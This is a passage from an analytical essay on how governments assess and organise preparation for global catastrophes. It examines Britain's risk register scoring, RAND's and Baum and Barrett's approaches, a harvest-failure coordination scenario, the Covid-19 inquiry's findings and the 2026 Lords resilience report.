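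Many of the other factors help in one catastrophe and hurt in another. Old electricity grids lack modern monitoring, but operators can run them by hand, as Ukrainian operators did after Russian cyberattacks. Livestock farming puts heavy pressure on the environment, but the grain fed to animals is a large reserve that people could eat in a year without a harvest. Isolation protects a country from disease but leaves it far from help when its infrastructure fails.

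Covid-19 showed how much a specific advantage, such as being an island, can matter. Islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, even though their health security was generally worse. In 2020 and 2021, places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 than normal, while other places had 166.5 more. Geography accounts for part of this difference. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere, so a country with land borders couldn't expect the same result from the same policy.

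Jehn and colleagues found no country that was resilient to everything. Australia came closest, although it relies on imported fuel and medicine and could be a target in a nuclear war because of its alliance with the United States. They also warn that a small group of researchers particularly interested in Australia and New Zealand wrote much of this literature. Other countries might look just as good if researchers studied them.

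A general plan can fail because of an event's scale as well as its cause. Quarantelli argues that a catastrophe differs from a disaster in kind. The 1985 Mexico City earthquake destroyed less than 2% of the city's housing, so most people who lost their homes had somewhere nearby to go. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90% of the homes on St. Croix, in the U.S. Virgin Islands, so people couldn't move in with relatives whose homes were also in ruins. In a catastrophe, police officers and doctors are among the victims, and neighbouring towns need the same supplies. Ordinary disaster plans rely on outside help, but in a global catastrophe there may be no unaffected area to send it.

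Some parts of an ordinary disaster plan should still work in a catastrophe. Quarantelli finds that people behave much the same in both disasters and catastrophes: they rarely panic or loot, and survivors do most of the search and rescue. Plans that rely on neighbours are therefore likely to hold up better in a catastrophe than plans that rely on convoys from the next region.

### Familiar disasters and "top hazards"

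Critics say all-hazards planning tends to cover only the disasters officials already know. *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War* traces this to James Lee Witt, who became the agency's director in 1993. His 18-page plan for renewing FEMA never mentioned civil defence. It folded the civil defence programmes into an all-hazards mission that, according to the article, had come to mean natural disasters. Domestic Preparedness' *A Sixth Framework?* says war is now hard to find on an all-hazards list. Boyd has criticized New Zealand's official risk assessment for the same bias towards familiar hazards.

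American planners have also drifted the other way, towards terrorism. *The Forgotten Lessons of Civil Defense for the Homeland Security Era* (2014) notes criticism that homeland security programmes put terrorism ahead of fires and floods. CNA's history suggests that this happens because attention follows the latest disaster. Attention went to terrorism after September 2001, to regional planning after the hurricanes of 2005, and to public health during the influenza pandemic of 2009. A government that planned for each hazard separately would face the same pressure, so the drift is only partly a fault of the all-hazards approach. But it is especially bad for global catastrophes, because supervolcanic eruptions and nuclear winters have no recent examples to draw attention to them.

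UNDRR's catalogue has gaps, so a longer list of hazards may not solve the problem. In *Taking an all-hazards approach to tackling global disaster risk*, Norris, Wright and colleagues (2020) describe a similar list of 300 hazards. Their rules allowed them to exclude a hazard for being too complex, which makes such gaps likely.

The other main criticism is that all-hazards plans are too general. In *The COVID-19 pandemic challenge to the All-Hazards Approach for disaster planning*, Peleg, Bodas and colleagues (2021) challenge the assumption that preparations for one hazard also work for the others, and cite a growing literature on the approach's flaws. In 2020, Moran Bodas, Thomas Kirsch and Kobi Peleg proposed a "top hazards" approach, in which a country picks the few hazards that threaten it most and prepares for those in depth. The risk-informed approach that the United States has used since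 2025 is similar. *Perennial disaster patterns in Central Europe since 2000* also follows this logic and recommends that the region's hospitals prioritize extreme temperatures, floods and storms.

The case for planning around the top hazards is strongest where money is short and the main dangers are well known. A general plan doesn't supply a hospital with ventilators, and the Israeli study found that equipment carries over less from one hazard to another than any other part of preparedness.

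For global catastrophes, the outcome depends heavily on how the country picks its top hazards. A record that starts in 2000 is almost useless for this, because if supereruptions occur once every 15,000 years, the chance of finding one in 25 years of data is about 1 in 600. A ranking that also counted severity could put pandemics and nuclear war near the top, but it would need probabilities for these events, and experts' estimates differ by large factors. If the country prepared in depth for the wrong three hazards, it would have few resources left for any others.

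Defenders of all-hazards planning reply that it never excluded special preparations. *A narrative literature review to inform the development of a health threats preparedness framework in Ireland* recommends both general and special preparations, since many elements of preparedness are common to all hazards but chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents need measures of their own. The chapters and appendices in FEMA's 1996 guidance were divided in the same way. Protecting people against a single hazard may also leave them more vulnerable to others, according to research cited in *Natural disaster preparedness in a multi-hazard environment*. The evacuation centres in Asia had much the same problem.

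The reply is right about the doctrine but does not answer the practical criticism. Officials writing the appendices will usually begin with familiar hazards such as floods. A government could guard against this by choosing a few catastrophes outside its own experience, requiring an appendix for each, and running exercises on them. An exercise on a year without a harvest, for example, would quickly show whether the food chapter relies on continued imports.

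## Can one national assessment compare all catastrophic risks?

A government that plans around its top hazards, or rehearses a few unfamiliar catastrophes, has to decide which ones matter most. Governments usually do this with a national risk assessment, which compares the main risks to the country and produces a list called a risk register. Britain's assessment is a good one to study because the government publishes much of its method. The Cabinet Office published the latest register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment.

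### How Britain makes its register

Officials begin by choosing the risks. They consult experts from government departments, intelligence agencies, universities and industry, and each risk gets an owner, usually a department, that has to assess it. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials aim for a representative range of risks rather than a complete list, so that planners can prepare for the consequences that many risks share. The 2026 edition has 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios.

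The owner then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Without a shared rule, one department might describe a mild outbreak and another the worst storm imaginable, making the two risks impossible to compare meaningfully. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a pandemic scenario in which an unknown pathogen causes symptoms in up to half the population. Editions of the register before 2023 used an influenza-like illness, on the reasoning that a plan for influenza would largely fit other airborne diseases. Since Covid-19, officials have begun to use several varied scenarios.

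The next step is to estimate likelihood, the chance that the scenario happens at least once in a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. The owner uses data and models to estimate the likelihood of a flood, while analysts estimate the likelihood of an attack by weighing the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their likely targets.

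A risk gets separate scores for likelihood and impact. To score impact, the owner rates the scenario from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Officials combine these ratings into one score, which depends largely on the most severe consequences. The table shows the likelihood scale and two of the impact scales from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

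| Score | Likelihood | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The 2026 edition keeps the same likelihood bands. It seems to keep the same death bands too, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes its "moderate" impact as up to 200 deaths.

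Panels of outside experts then challenge the scores, and officials place each risk on a grid, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. The pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so it sits near the top right corner.

### Global catastrophes on the British grid

Only six entries reach the top impact band. They are a pandemic, a national power outage, a failure of the water supply, a nuclear accident in Britain, a nuclear accident abroad, and the largest chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Of these, the pandemic is the clearest case of a global catastrophe.

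Nuclear war appears as "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies", with an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 1–5%. The 2025 edition put the likelihood one band higher. Officials mainly score effects inside Britain, even for events abroad. On the fatality scale, an impact of 4 means at most 1,000 deaths, which is hard to reconcile with a nuclear winter that could starve billions. The scenario must be either a small exchange or one whose smoke barely affects the harvest. The published entries on conflict cover conventional attacks on Britain and its allies. The UK government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public version, so the classified version may cover more.

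The register lists volcanic eruptions only as a moderate-impact risk, which excludes anything like a supereruption. The 2025 edition had no entry for an asteroid impact, and the additions the government highlighted in 2026 mostly concern cyberattacks, data centres and public services.

Climate change and AI are on a separate list. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) assesses 26 chronic risks, which it defines as long-term challenges that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. The government assesses them separately because scores for probability and impact work less well for slow, systemic problems. Departments must still show how chronic risks make sudden ones worse, as when AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. But because the lists are separate, nobody can use the grid to compare AI with a pandemic. The definition of a chronic risk also fits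 only some of what AI could do. An AI system that breaks into a power company in a few hours is a sudden emergency. The grid covers that case as a cyberattack, but it has no obvious place for an AI catastrophe that doesn't resemble an existing entry.

### How a grid can hide extreme risks

Suppose one event has a 1% chance each year of killing 1,000 people, and another has a 0.01% chance each year of killing 10 million. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year from the first and 1,000 a year from the second. The British scale puts 1,000 deaths at the top of band 4 and more than 1,000 in band 5, so an event that kills 1,001 people gets the same score for deaths as one that kills 10 million.

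The likelihood scores worsen the problem. Over five years, the smaller event has a 4.9% chance of happening and scores 3, while the larger one has a 0.05% chance and scores 1. Anyone reading the grid would see two events in the same impact band and would probably give priority to the much more likely one, even though its expected toll is a hundred times lower.

The scale could distinguish the two events if it had more bands. The upper limit of each death band is five times that of the band below, and if this pattern continued, 10 million deaths would score 10. The published pandemic scenario would also go beyond the present scale. About 34 million people would fall ill, and if 1% of them died, a rate chosen only for illustration, the 340,000 deaths would score 8 on the extended scale.

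The scale also groups rare events together at the low end. RAND estimates that a supereruption has about a 0.03% chance of happening in any five years, and a globally devastating asteroid impact has a 0.00005% chance. Both score 1, although the supereruption is nearly 700 times as likely.

The two time windows also distort the comparison between attacks and accidents. An attack with a steady 2% chance each year scores 3, because its chance over two years is 4%, while an accident with the same yearly chance scores 4, because its chance over five years is 9.6%.

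The scenario rule excludes highly unlikely extremes, which removes some of the most important information before anyone draws the grid. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country faces a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills 100,000 people and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 20 million. The milder pandemic contributes 10,000 expected deaths and the extreme one 20,000, so a department that excluded the extreme one as too unlikely would leave out two-thirds of the expected deaths.

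A reasonable defence of this approach is that the register is mainly for emergency planners, and that the UK government uses it to build general capabilities that work whatever the cause. For that purpose, it may be enough to know that a power failure and a pandemic would both overwhelm ordinary services. But planners also have to decide how large a capability to build, and stores for 2,000 casualties would be almost useless for 2 million. The UK government also tells businesses and emergency planners that its common scales let them compare threats accurately and set priorities, which is not true for the largest risks.

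Officials could fix much of this easily by adding impact bands above 5 and likelihood bands below 1, and by using the same period for every risk. They could also give the worst risks a second, more extreme scenario, which their existing rules already allow if the impacts or the planning would differ substantially.

### Boyd and Wilson's criticism and the New Zealand case

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, argued in 2023 that national assessments leave out nearly all of the largest risks. They also objected that governments rarely justify the assumptions behind their rankings, such as how far ahead to look, which scenario to use and how heavily to discount future harm. They want assessments to cover global catastrophes and longer periods, and the public and outside experts to help examine the assumptions.

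Looking further ahead would be of limited help. Over a century, the event that kills 1,001 people has a 63% chance of happening and would score 5 on the British likelihood scale. The one that kills 10 million has a 1% chance and would score 2. The smaller event would still look more important, because a longer period raises the chance of both but doesn't separate their impacts. A longer period would, however, make it harder to dismiss a rare event as irrelevant.

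Wider consultation can also help catch risks that the assessment would otherwise miss. In the British system, departments are responsible for individual risks, so a danger that doesn't clearly belong to any department may never be scored. Outside experts can point it out, but only if they see the list early enough. Secrecy limits this scrutiny, because the British government groups some sensitive risks on the public grid and shows only their average score, so outsiders can't check the individual assessments.

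A national assessment can compare only the risks that officials include, however well it scores them. The draft New Zealand government briefing that Wilson, Kerr and Boyd reviewed in 2025 left out both AI and any catastrophe that blocks sunlight. A sunlight catastrophe would affect New Zealand's own harvests, fuel and trade, and a national assessment is meant to cover such domestic effects. It may seem like other countries' problem because New Zealand could do little to prevent a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere.

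### RAND's assessment without a ranking

The 2024 American study by Willis and colleagues covers the kind of event for which the British risk grid works badly. They assessed the six risks that Congress had named and deliberately did not centre their work on ranking them by probability and impact.

They relied on unclassified research, mostly from a search for studies published between January 2013 and September 2023. The results show that scholars have studied these risks unevenly. In the main database, the search found 251 articles on extreme climate change, 114 on nuclear war, 108 on pandemics, 88 on AI and only 16 on supervolcanoes. It also found 178 on asteroids, but that count is probably too high because the search term "meteor*" also picks up "meteorology". The cut-off date matters most for AI, since it excludes later tests of what AI systems can do.

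For each risk, the team asked the same questions about causes, consequences, evidence and possible action. They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability and the loss of human capabilities. For AI, climate policy and pandemics, they also highlighted net risk, the risk that remains after counting the benefits of a technology and any protective measures.

Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not focusing on probabilities. There is too little evidence for many of the estimates, and asking experts for numbers doesn't solve the problem when the risk is new or poorly understood. The six risks also arise from very different processes, so a comparison of probabilities "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

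Instead, they trace how each catastrophe could unfold to show where someone could intervene. In their example of a solar storm, engineers could shield electrical equipment or set the grid to switch off automatically when a warning comes. Utilities could keep spare high-voltage transformers, which take a long time to make, and governments could store food for the weeks before power returns. A planner can compare these options without knowing the exact chance of a storm.

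The team identifies four factors behind the changes in these risks:

- the speed and nature of technological change
- how well countries govern and coordinate at the global level
- failures of human development, which threaten the stability of societies
- interactions among the hazards

The factors are broad, and the study doesn't measure how much each contributes. They are more useful as a list of things to watch than as an explanation of any particular rise in risk.

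The study's most practical advice is to match the type of management to the quality of the evidence and the geographical reach of the harm.

| Evidence and reach | Examples | Recommended approach |
|---|---|---|
| Better evidence, regional harm | Small asteroids; local effects of eruptions; natural hazards that climate change makes worse | Write plans and test them within existing national systems |
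| Better evidence, global harm | Natural pandemics; large asteroids; worldwide effects of very large eruptions | Plan with other countries and share monitoring |
| Weak evidence | AI; extreme climate change; deliberately caused pandemics | Test strategies against many scenarios; run games and exercises; fund research |

This is a sensible way to choose planning methods. A detailed evacuation plan makes sense for a volcano whose ash and flows scientists can map, but it would be a poor way to prepare for an AI catastrophe that nobody can describe. But an agency could treat weak evidence as a reason to do less. Willis and colleagues recommend "plans and strategies" where the evidence is adequate, yet the least understood risks could be the largest. The table also doesn't help a finance ministry decide whether to spend the next billion dollars on vaccines or AI research.

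### Ranking measures instead of risks

Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett's proposal for an integrated assessment addresses the finance ministry's question more directly. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, ask what the risks are, how large they are, which actions could reduce them and by how much. They put the emphasis on the actions, because a large risk may offer few good opportunities to reduce it. Their measure of an action's value for money is:

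Cost-effectiveness = (P₀ − P₁) × X / C

P₀ is the chance of a global catastrophe without a given action, P₁ is the chance with it, X is the severity of the catastrophe and C is the cost of the action. If X is the same for every catastrophe, it cancels out when a government compares two actions, leaving only the reduction in probability per dollar.

Choosing the best actions within a fixed budget is what mathematicians call the knapsack problem. Suppose a government has $10 billion and three possible projects, each of which it must fund fully or not at all. The first costs $6 billion and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.07 percentage points. The others cost $5 billion each and lower it by 0.055 and 0.05 points. The first project gives the most protection per dollar, but it leaves too little money for either of the others. Funding the other two together lowers the chance by 0.105 points,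 50% more than the first project does. The government can work this out without ranking the risks.

The calculation still needs an estimate of how much each project would lower the chance of catastrophe, which was also the weakest number in Shulman and Thornley's case for a $400 billion programme. Cancelling X has a drawback too, as Baum and Barrett acknowledge, because it counts a catastrophe from which civilization recovers in 50 years the same as extinction.

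Numerical estimates of each risk matter less when one measure protects against several risks. For example, a government deciding whether to build a food reserve doesn't need to know whether a supereruption or a nuclear war is more likely, only whether the two risks together justify the cost. The estimates matter more when a measure lowers one risk and raises another. Baum and Barrett's example is artificial superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people), which might prevent other catastrophes if its goals were safe but might cause one if they weren't. The decision to launch it would therefore depend on the size of all the other risks as well as its own.

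For this reason, they recommend that analysts study systems of risks and whole sets of actions together. Their paper offers a framework and some initial work, but a full assessment would need far more data than they had.

### Can anyone compare such different numbers?

Even the risk from asteroids is uncertain, though it should be the easiest to assess because astronomers can count them and the physics is simple. Baum and Barrett describe a 2016 study by Reinhardt and colleagues that accounted for speed, angle and density as well as size. It found that an asteroid only 300 metres across could cause a "cataclysmic" impact, whereas earlier studies had set the minimum at about a kilometre. Reinhardt's group defined a cataclysmic impact as one that releases at least 200 megatons of energy, but nobody knows what that would do to civilization.

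The choice of threshold has a large effect on the ranking. Willis and colleagues expect an asteroid of about 300 metres to strike once in 100,000 years and one of about 3 kilometres once in 10 million. They class the smaller one as a threat to a country, not the world. If it could cause a global catastrophe, impacts of that severity might be up to 100 times as frequent as the 3-kilometre estimate. Supereruptions would then be about seven times as frequent as such impacts, rather than nearly 700 times. So even for the best-understood hazard, uncertainty about how an impact would affect people can be greater than uncertainty about how often one occurs.

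Nuclear war is much harder to assess. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a reliable analysis should include a realistic and, in principle, complete description of all the ways the present could lead to the outcomes of concern. No analyst can list every crisis, mistake and misunderstanding that might start a nuclear war, so any single estimate of its probability omits some routes to war, and nobody knows how much they would add.

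A government can still compare catastrophic risks if it uses ranges and accepts that some pairs have no clear order. It can be fairly confident that supereruptions are more frequent than catastrophic asteroid impacts, because this holds under either asteroid threshold. It can't say whether nuclear war is more or less likely than a supereruption, because the chance of a supereruption this century is about 0.7%, while published estimates for nuclear war range from negligible to more than 80%.

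Ranges would also show how uncertain the estimates in the British grid are. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the government puts the likelihood of a major digital outage between 1% and over 25%, with an impact from moderate to catastrophic. The UK government draws lines to show this uncertainty on the pages for individual risks, but the summary grid gives each risk only one position. A reader who sees only the summary would think the estimates far more precise than they are.

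The United States plans a National Risk Register and the European Union plans a joint assessment, so both could avoid the problems of the British grid. That grid is a reasonable format for floods, rail accidents and most cyberattacks. Global catastrophes need a separate comparison that sets no upper limit on deaths, gives a range for each estimate, rates the evidence, and lists possible measures with their costs. Officials could then look for measures that remain worthwhile across most of the ranges. Where a choice depends on a number that nobody can estimate well, such as the chance of nuclear war, ministers would have to make a judgement and explain it.

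## What does a whole-of-government approach require?

After ministers have judged which catastrophes matter most, they still need several departments to prepare for them together. Recchia and Belfield, two Cambridge risk researchers, argue that dangers from technology, the environment, biology and warfare don't fit the way governments divide their work, and that even understanding them requires a whole-of-government framework. Acting on them is harder, because a joint plan usually requires at least one department to accept a loss.

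### A harvest failure that lasts for years

Suppose a very large eruption or a nuclear war blocks enough sunlight to ruin harvests for several years, and a country of 30 million people has 10 million tonnes of grain in store at the start. If each person ate 0.6 kilograms a day, or about 2,100 calories, the country would need 6.6 million tonnes a year to feed its people. In a normal year, its farm animals eat another 6 million tonnes and its biofuel plants use 1 million.

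If the government reserved all the grain for people at once, the store would last 18 months. If it took six months to decide, and the animals and fuel plants carried on as usual, the store would last only 12. Each month of delay costs the country about a month of food. (This leaves out imports, later harvests and the meat from slaughtered animals.)

The agriculture ministry would probably see the danger first, in its crop forecasts. It could tell farmers to slaughter most of their animals early, but farmers would want compensation, which the finance ministry would have to pay. The agriculture ministry could not stop biofuel production, because the energy ministry sets the rules on how much biofuel goes into petrol. The energy ministry would be trying to heat a colder country with less solar power, so it might want more biofuel. It would also have to divide scarce natural gas between homes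 and fertilizer factories.

The trade ministry might ban grain exports. The foreign ministry would object if the neighbours who buy the grain also supply the country's diesel. It could try to negotiate an exchange of grain for fuel, but it controls neither. Food distributors would need the defence ministry's trucks, fuel and guards just when the ministry wanted to keep them in case hunger led to war. Foreign grain would be cheapest in the first few days, before other governments understood what was happening, but a finance ministry doesn't normally spend billions on a forecast that is a few days old.

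Each ministry would be doing its job properly, and yet five decisions would have no owner:

- how many years the grain has to last, which sets the ration
- how to divide the grain among people, animals and fuel
- how to divide fuel and power among homes, farms, factories and the army
- whether to keep exporting, and what to ask for in return
- how certain the forecast must be before any of this begins

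Most of the other decisions depend on the first. If the agriculture ministry plans for one bad year and the finance ministry for three, they will disagree about how many cattle to slaughter. A prime minister could make all five decisions in an afternoon, but only if officials had already worked out the options and the slaughterhouses, ration cards and purchase contracts were ready to carry them out.

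### What joined-up government tried

Governments have long dealt with problems that fall between departments, though mostly smaller ones than global catastrophic risk. In the late 1990s Tony Blair's government in Britain made "joined-up government" a slogan, and Australia and others followed with their own versions, called "whole of government". Christopher Pollitt's 2003 survey of the research, *Joined-up Government*, lists four aims: to stop policies from undermining each other, use scarce resources better, bring together people who work on the same problem, and give citizens one service instead of several disconnected ones.

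The tools included units at the centre of government, targets shared between departments, pooled budgets and joint local offices. Efforts to reduce rough sleeping produced one of the clearest results. Blair's Social Exclusion Unit, a small team in the Cabinet Office, studied the problem and proposed a target of cutting it by two-thirds. The government then set up a Rough Sleepers Unit with a single head and a budget of about £200 million over three years. The official count for England fell from about 1,850 people in 1998 to about 530 in 2001, meeting the target early.

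The money and the target may have mattered as much as the coordination, and some homelessness workers disputed the count. Rough sleeping is also easier to measure, because officials can count people in doorways every year. A joint programme against catastrophe has to measure readiness instead, for example by how many weeks it would take to start rationing, because nobody can count the famines that a food plan has prevented.

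Evaluations of joined-up government more often describe how the cooperation went than measure whether it changed results. The Blair government acknowledged in its own report *Wiring It Up* (2000) that joint working makes accountability less clear and success harder to measure, and that staff spend a great deal of time on the arrangements themselves. Tom Christensen and Per Lægreid, in a 2007 review of whole-of-government reforms, add that such cooperation takes a long time to build. Governments don't always allow that time. The Social Exclusion Unit left the Cabinet Office in 2002, a smaller task force replaced it in 2006, and a new government closed that in 2010. The initiative lasted thirteen years in all, which is very short compared with the interval between supereruptions.

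### What Covid-19 exposed in Britain

Britain deals with most large emergencies through a lead department, the single ministry responsible for a given risk. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011), the lead department identifies serious risks and ensures that response and recovery plans exist. Other departments support it, and the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and coordinates the other departments, helps where necessary. The Department of Health and Social Care was the lead department for pandemics.

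As chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, her first report, found this model "fundamentally unsuited" to what she calls whole-system civil emergencies, those that affect every part of the state at once. She gives four reasons:

1. The government assigned each risk to a department without asking whether it could become a whole-system emergency. A pandemic can cause social and economic crises that a health ministry has no means of handling.
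2. Coordinating every other department is too large a task for one that also has to run its ordinary services.
3. Preparation involves trade-offs that a lead department can't settle. If the health department wanted screening facilities at the border, it would need the Home Office to build them, while the trade and foreign ministries might reasonably object. If it wanted economic support for people and businesses in a pandemic, the Treasury might object to the cost.
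4. Emergencies cross the internal borders of the United Kingdom, so somebody has to work with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

The third reason matters most, because the health department couldn't fix it with more staff or better planners. The harvest scenario has the same problem, since an agriculture minister can't order an energy minister to close a biofuel plant.

When Covid-19 arrived, the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office took charge in practice, so the people who led the response were not those who had been responsible for preparing it. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that "too much was asked" of the health department early on.

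Some of the failures came more from having too many separate bodies than from the lead-department model. Public Health England had at least nine teams supporting its preparedness work, from mathematical modellers to behavioural scientists, and two further boards dealt with pandemic influenza. Yet Hallett found that together they did not provide a permanent capacity to handle a health emergency at scale, which came only with a new agency in October 2021. Emma Reed, a senior official whose remit included pandemic preparedness, said that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. One programme dealt with dangerous infectious diseases and another with pandemic influenza, but nobody properly considered whether the methods of the first could help the second, and the ministerial committee that might have asked no longer existed.

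Several witnesses defended the system by saying that the people who worked in it understood it. In Northern Ireland, Denis McMahon, the top official in the executive's central office, said that the place was small enough to "get everybody into the room at the same time". Hallett had some sympathy for this argument in Northern Ireland's case but still preferred a simpler structure. Informal contacts help in a crisis, but they depend on particular people staying in their jobs, and officials can't make a decision that requires a minister. Northern Ireland had no ministers from January 2017 to January 2020, after its power-sharing government collapsed. Officials kept services running on one-year budgets but could not make long-term strategic decisions. About 46 meetings between ministers from the two parts of Ireland did not take place, even though diseases spread freely across the island.

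Hallett recommended that each of the UK's four governments have a single cabinet-level committee for whole-system emergencies, chaired by the government's leader or deputy leader, and a single group of senior officials to carry out its policy. The UK government would abolish the lead-department model for these emergencies and put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. A new independent body, established by law, would advise all four governments. She wanted the committees in place within a year and the groups below them streamlined within two. She was "reluctant to recommend yet another change", because frequent reorganization can itself weaken preparedness.

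### How the government answered

The UK Government (2025) accepted most of this in principle but kept the lead departments. It had already created a cabinet committee for resilience, with the health secretary as a standing member. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, chaired it, rather than the prime minister or deputy prime minister. A board made up of directors from across the government meets monthly, and senior officials from the three devolved governments attend.

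For risks that the national assessment rates as catastrophic, the lead department stays responsible for preparation, but the Cabinet Office has a larger role. It is writing a plan for each such risk that sets out who makes decisions and what should trigger a move to central control. It can help departments correct problems and take unresolved ones to the cabinet committee. It is expected to lead the response if a catastrophe happens, though the prime minister decides when to take control away from the lead department.

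The two positions are closer than the word "abolish" suggests, because under both the Cabinet Office would monitor departments, support them and refer disputes upwards. They differ over who is answerable before the emergency. If an exercise showed that the borders were not ready for a pandemic, Hallett would hold the Cabinet Office answerable, while the government would hold the health department answerable, even though the Home Office runs the borders. The government's arrangement gives Parliament a familiar minister to question, but that minister can truthfully reply that the decision was someone else's to make.

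The arrangement could also leave out some catastrophes because it depends on the national risk assessment. Risks in the assessment get a lead department, but only those whose impact officials score as catastrophic get the stronger Cabinet Office role. The public register has no catastrophic entry for harvest failure. Unless the classified version differs, harvest failure would not get the stronger role designed for emergencies that need many departments, even though it would need the most.

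The government has since reorganized the centre again. In 2025 it merged two units, one for long-term resilience and one for crisis response, into a single directorate, according to the Cabinet Office's July progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). That should help with one of the problems Hallett found, because the same organization now works on both emergency preparation and response. The government has also held its largest ever pandemic exercise and begun a review of the Civil Contingencies Act, the 2004 law on emergencies.

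In November 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026) added more detail. The 79-page guide describes what a lead department should do at each stage of an emergency, what support other departments are expected to give it, and what the Cabinet Office does in a catastrophe. Departments can use it to assess themselves and to show others that their arrangements work. A common standard helps because departments can easily ignore a vague duty to support the lead. But departments have a reason to rate themselves generously, so the value of these assessments depends heavily on who checks them.

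### The 2026 Lords report

Ten days earlier, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee had published a much harsher view in *Are we ready?*, calling the government apparently complacent and the country underprepared. It found dozens of committees, strategies and plans with "resilience" in their titles, most of which don't link up. Most plans also cover one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, rather than several that happen together or cause one another.

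*Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021) asked the government to explain how its planned resilience strategy would fit with its other strategies. It suggested the national AI strategy as a model, since that document already explained how it fit with others. Five years later, the committee was still asking for a single national strategy with clear responsibilities and measurable objectives.

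The committee's most striking example is medicines. Britain imports 80% of the active ingredient for its penicillin antibiotics from China, and its last antibiotic factory closed in 2025. This could happen without anyone choosing it. A health service saves money by buying from the cheapest supplier, and an industry ministry may see little reason to rescue one small factory. The danger becomes clear only when someone considers both decisions together with Britain's relations with China.

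The committee wants a cabinet minister whose only job is resilience, supported by a chief resilience officer at the highest rank of the civil service. It also wants the prime minister to make an annual statement to Parliament, and regional centres to connect national decisions with local action. Local Resilience Forums, the partnerships in which councils, emergency services and health bodies plan together, would get legal status and reliable funding. The government has appointed five chief resilience officers, but they work in local pilot schemes and have no authority over national departments.

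Angela Eagle, the Security Minister, argued against a dedicated minister in her evidence to the committee (UK Parliament). Her own job covers both the Home Office and the Cabinet Office. She said that because risks are increasingly connected, it makes sense for the minister who deals with organized crime and terrorism to deal with resilience too. But in a Commons debate in June 2026, an MP who asked whether the British state was properly structured for these threats complained that the minister's brief was split between two departments (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

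Eagle's argument is strong for sabotage and cyberattacks, where the police and intelligence agencies know most about the threat. It is much weaker for eruptions, pandemics and failed harvests, where resilience depends on health, agriculture, energy and finance. A minister responsible for both resilience and terrorism will understandably spend most of their time on terrorism.

### Five designs compared

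A government can assign responsibility for catastrophic risk in at least five ways, which it can combine. The table describes how each usually works in a parliamentary system like Britain's.

| Design | Authority | Money | Information | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead department for each risk | Strong in its own field, weak over other departments | Its own budget, which everyday services also need | Best on the hazard, weaker on effects elsewhere | High: ministries outlast governments |
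| Unit at the centre | Borrowed from the head of government | Little, unless it gets a fund | Broad, but departments supply most of it | Low to moderate: depends on the prime minister's interest |
| Dedicated minister | A voice in cabinet, but no power over colleagues | Only if a budget comes with the post | As good as the supporting staff | Low: the next reshuffle can end it |
| Chief risk or resilience officer | Can challenge officials, cannot overrule ministers | Usually none | Broad, if departments have to share | Moderate: can outlast ministers, but not a hostile government |
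| Independent statutory body | Can advise and criticize, cannot give orders | Its own running costs | Independent, but needs access to secrets | High: only a new law can abolish it |

The designs fail in different ways, which is a reason to combine them. A central unit with the prime minister's support can settle a dispute over biofuel in a day, but it loses its influence when the prime minister loses interest. A statutory body can't settle disputes, but it will keep publishing reports when the prime minister changes.

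For years, British parliamentarians have asked for the last two designs. A Lords committee proposed a government chief risk officer in its 2021 report on extreme risks. When the Lords debated that report, one peer recalled that officials had called the national risk assessment a gold standard and had expected a coronavirus pandemic to kill up to 100 people (Parallel Parliament, 2023). By the time of the debate, Covid-19 had killed some 211,000 people in Britain. A witness at another committee hearing complained that the government had never created the post (UK Parliament transcript). The witness wanted two layers of checking: an empowered official outside the department responsible for a risk, and independent experts who answer to Parliament.

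The usual model for the statutory body is Britain's Climate Change Committee, which advises on emission limits and reports to Parliament on whether the government is meeting them. Lord Browne raised the idea in the same 2023 debate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). Hallett's independent body would be similar, and Westminster Brief's *Defence Readiness Bill* reports that in July 2026 a peer again called for one that would be "marking the Government's homework". Resilience is harder to check than compliance with a legal emissions target, because no single number measures it and some of the evidence is secret. The body would need a legal right to see classified plans, and the government would have to set standards precise enough to show when they have not been met.

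### Would the centre do any better?

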